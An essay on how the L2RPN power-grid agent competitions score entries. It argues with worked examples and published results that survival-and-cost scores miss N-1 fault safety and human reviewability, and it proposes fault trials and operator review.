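The competitions are stricter than real operating rules in that any loss of supply ends the scenario. The European regulation defines a blackout state as the loss of more than half of the demand in an operator's area, or a total absence of voltage there for at least three minutes. It also normally exempts operators from the N-1 rule where a fault would have only local consequences in their own area.

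An agent gets no credit for limiting the damage from a severe fault. If it keeps 95% of consumers supplied, it receives the same blackout penalty as an agent that loses the entire grid at the same moment.

Adding load shedding would require a higher price for unserved energy. In the example of the three lines, an agent can relieve the remaining two by redispatching 40 MW, which costs €4,000 an hour. If it could instead disconnect 40 MW of consumers at €100 per megawatt-hour, it would pay €4,000 an hour for the unserved energy and €2,000 for turning down generators at the sending end. That total is only 50% more than the cost of redispatching, so an agent might disconnect consumers routinely whenever redispatching was slow or slightly more expensive. At a value of lost load of €10,000 per megawatt-hour, the unserved energy alone would cost €400,000 an hour, which would give an agent good reason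 to avoid load shedding.

### The case for a simple score

In their paper on the 2019 edition, Marot and colleagues say they chose a competition because it separates the problem from the method for solving it, so experts from different fields can compete on equal terms within the same time. It also makes results easier to reproduce, because the organisers run every program themselves and winners have to publish their code. A score based on cost and survival suits these aims because it does not depend on how an agent works and needs little beyond what the simulator already calculates. After the second 2020 competition, the organisers added that the normalised scores were easier to interpret and let them compare the two tracks.

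The competition organizers also see the agents as assistants. The winning entry in 2019 used a learned model to suggest actions and expert rules to check them in the simulator. Marot and colleagues note that operators have worked in much the same way. Serré and colleagues hope that AI will help dispatchers, the engineers who run the grid, make better decisions.

There are fairly good reasons for leaving out load shedding. Operators would probably want to decide for themselves whom to disconnect, and any price put on disconnection would be open to dispute.

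These reasons are much weaker for the N-1 rule. The results of a fault check would be just as comparable between agents, and the check would work with any method. It would also take a manageable amount of computing time. On the 59-line grid of the robustness track, simulating the loss of every line every 15 minutes takes about 950,000 calculations over the 24 weeks. If each takes as long as one step of the fast simulator, the check needs about 26 minutes, compared with 78 seconds for running the weeks once. On one machine, checking all 2,700 validation submissions would take 48 days, but checking one final entry from each of the 64 teams would take little more than a day.

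A human supervisor would reduce the danger of an unsafe proposal, because the control room has to simulate possible faults anyway. But an assistant is useful only if enough of its proposals pass that check, and operators can't tell from the score whether enough do.

If the agents are assistants, it matters even more that people can understand their switching, because someone has to review every change. The organisers can easily count the changes from the logs they already have. Judging whether people can understand the changes takes more work and is harder to do consistently, so the case for a simple score is stronger on that point. The organisers concluded in 2019 that they needed more representative scores.

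### Two agents with the same score

Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a town between 17:00 and 23:00 every day. Agent B leaves the standard layout in place, so each line carries 80 MW. Agent A changes the layout of one substation at 17:00, which sends 45 MW by a longer route with plenty of spare capacity and leaves 65 MW on each of the three lines. Nothing fails, total losses are the same in both cases, and both agents finish the week with a score of 80.

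If one of the three lines fails during the evening, A's two remaining lines carry 97.5 MW each and stay within their limits. B's two remaining lines carry 120 MW each and will trip after about 15 minutes. If B's list of actions does not include the substation change, and the generators near the town can raise their output by only 5 MW per step, B can shift only 15 MW of the 40 MW it needs to shift before the lines trip. The town then loses its supply and the scenario ends.

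If each line fails once a year at a random time, B's grid collapses about every 16 months, but B would still have a 71% chance of getting through 24 test weeks without a blackout. An opponent that attacks once a day, at a random hour and on one of ten lines that include these three, would make B fail in about 42% of weeks. If the opponent's list left out these three lines, B would never fail.

The less safe agent can even score higher. If A had no suitable substation change, it could protect the town by redispatching 40 MW every evening, but this would cost €168,000 over the week and lower its score to 78.4, below B's 80. A's original solution would probably have scored higher than B's under the 2019 score, which rewarded spare capacity on heavily loaded lines.

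Something similar happened when Marot and colleagues ran several real agents on both the WCCI competition and the robustness track, which differed only in the opponent.

| Agent | Score without the opponent | Score with the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| State Grid of China | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| Baidu's earlier entry, from WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 |

State Grid's agent led Baidu's by 2.5 points without attacks, a gap that could easily be luck, but trailed it by 16 points with attacks. Baidu's earlier entry, trained without an opponent, lost two thirds of its score when attacked.

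Checking every line every 15 minutes would distinguish A from B even in a week without faults. The highest loading on these lines after a fault would be 97.5% for A and, during a quarter of the week, 120% for B. But this check would be unfair to an agent that leaves the lines at 80 MW and reliably makes the right substation change after a fault. Such an agent could satisfy the European rule, which counts available remedies.

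The organisers could recognise it by adding fault trials. They would copy the grid at a random moment in a test week, disconnect a random line and let the agent continue for an hour. They would also have to copy the agent's memory, since some agents base decisions on what they did earlier. A thousand trials would take 12,000 steps, a quarter of the number in the normal 24-week evaluation. On a grid with 59 lines, B would fail about 13 of the trials because of these three lines, while A would fail none. Disconnecting mostly heavily loaded lines would reveal the difference in fewer trials.

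Neither measurement shows whether a person could supervise the agent. To test this, the organisers could show experienced operators a sample of its proposals, give them five minutes for each, and record how many they approve, reject or cannot judge in time. The organisers could start with the switching sequences of the three leading 2020 agents, without naming the teams, to find out whether operators really prefer Baidu's.
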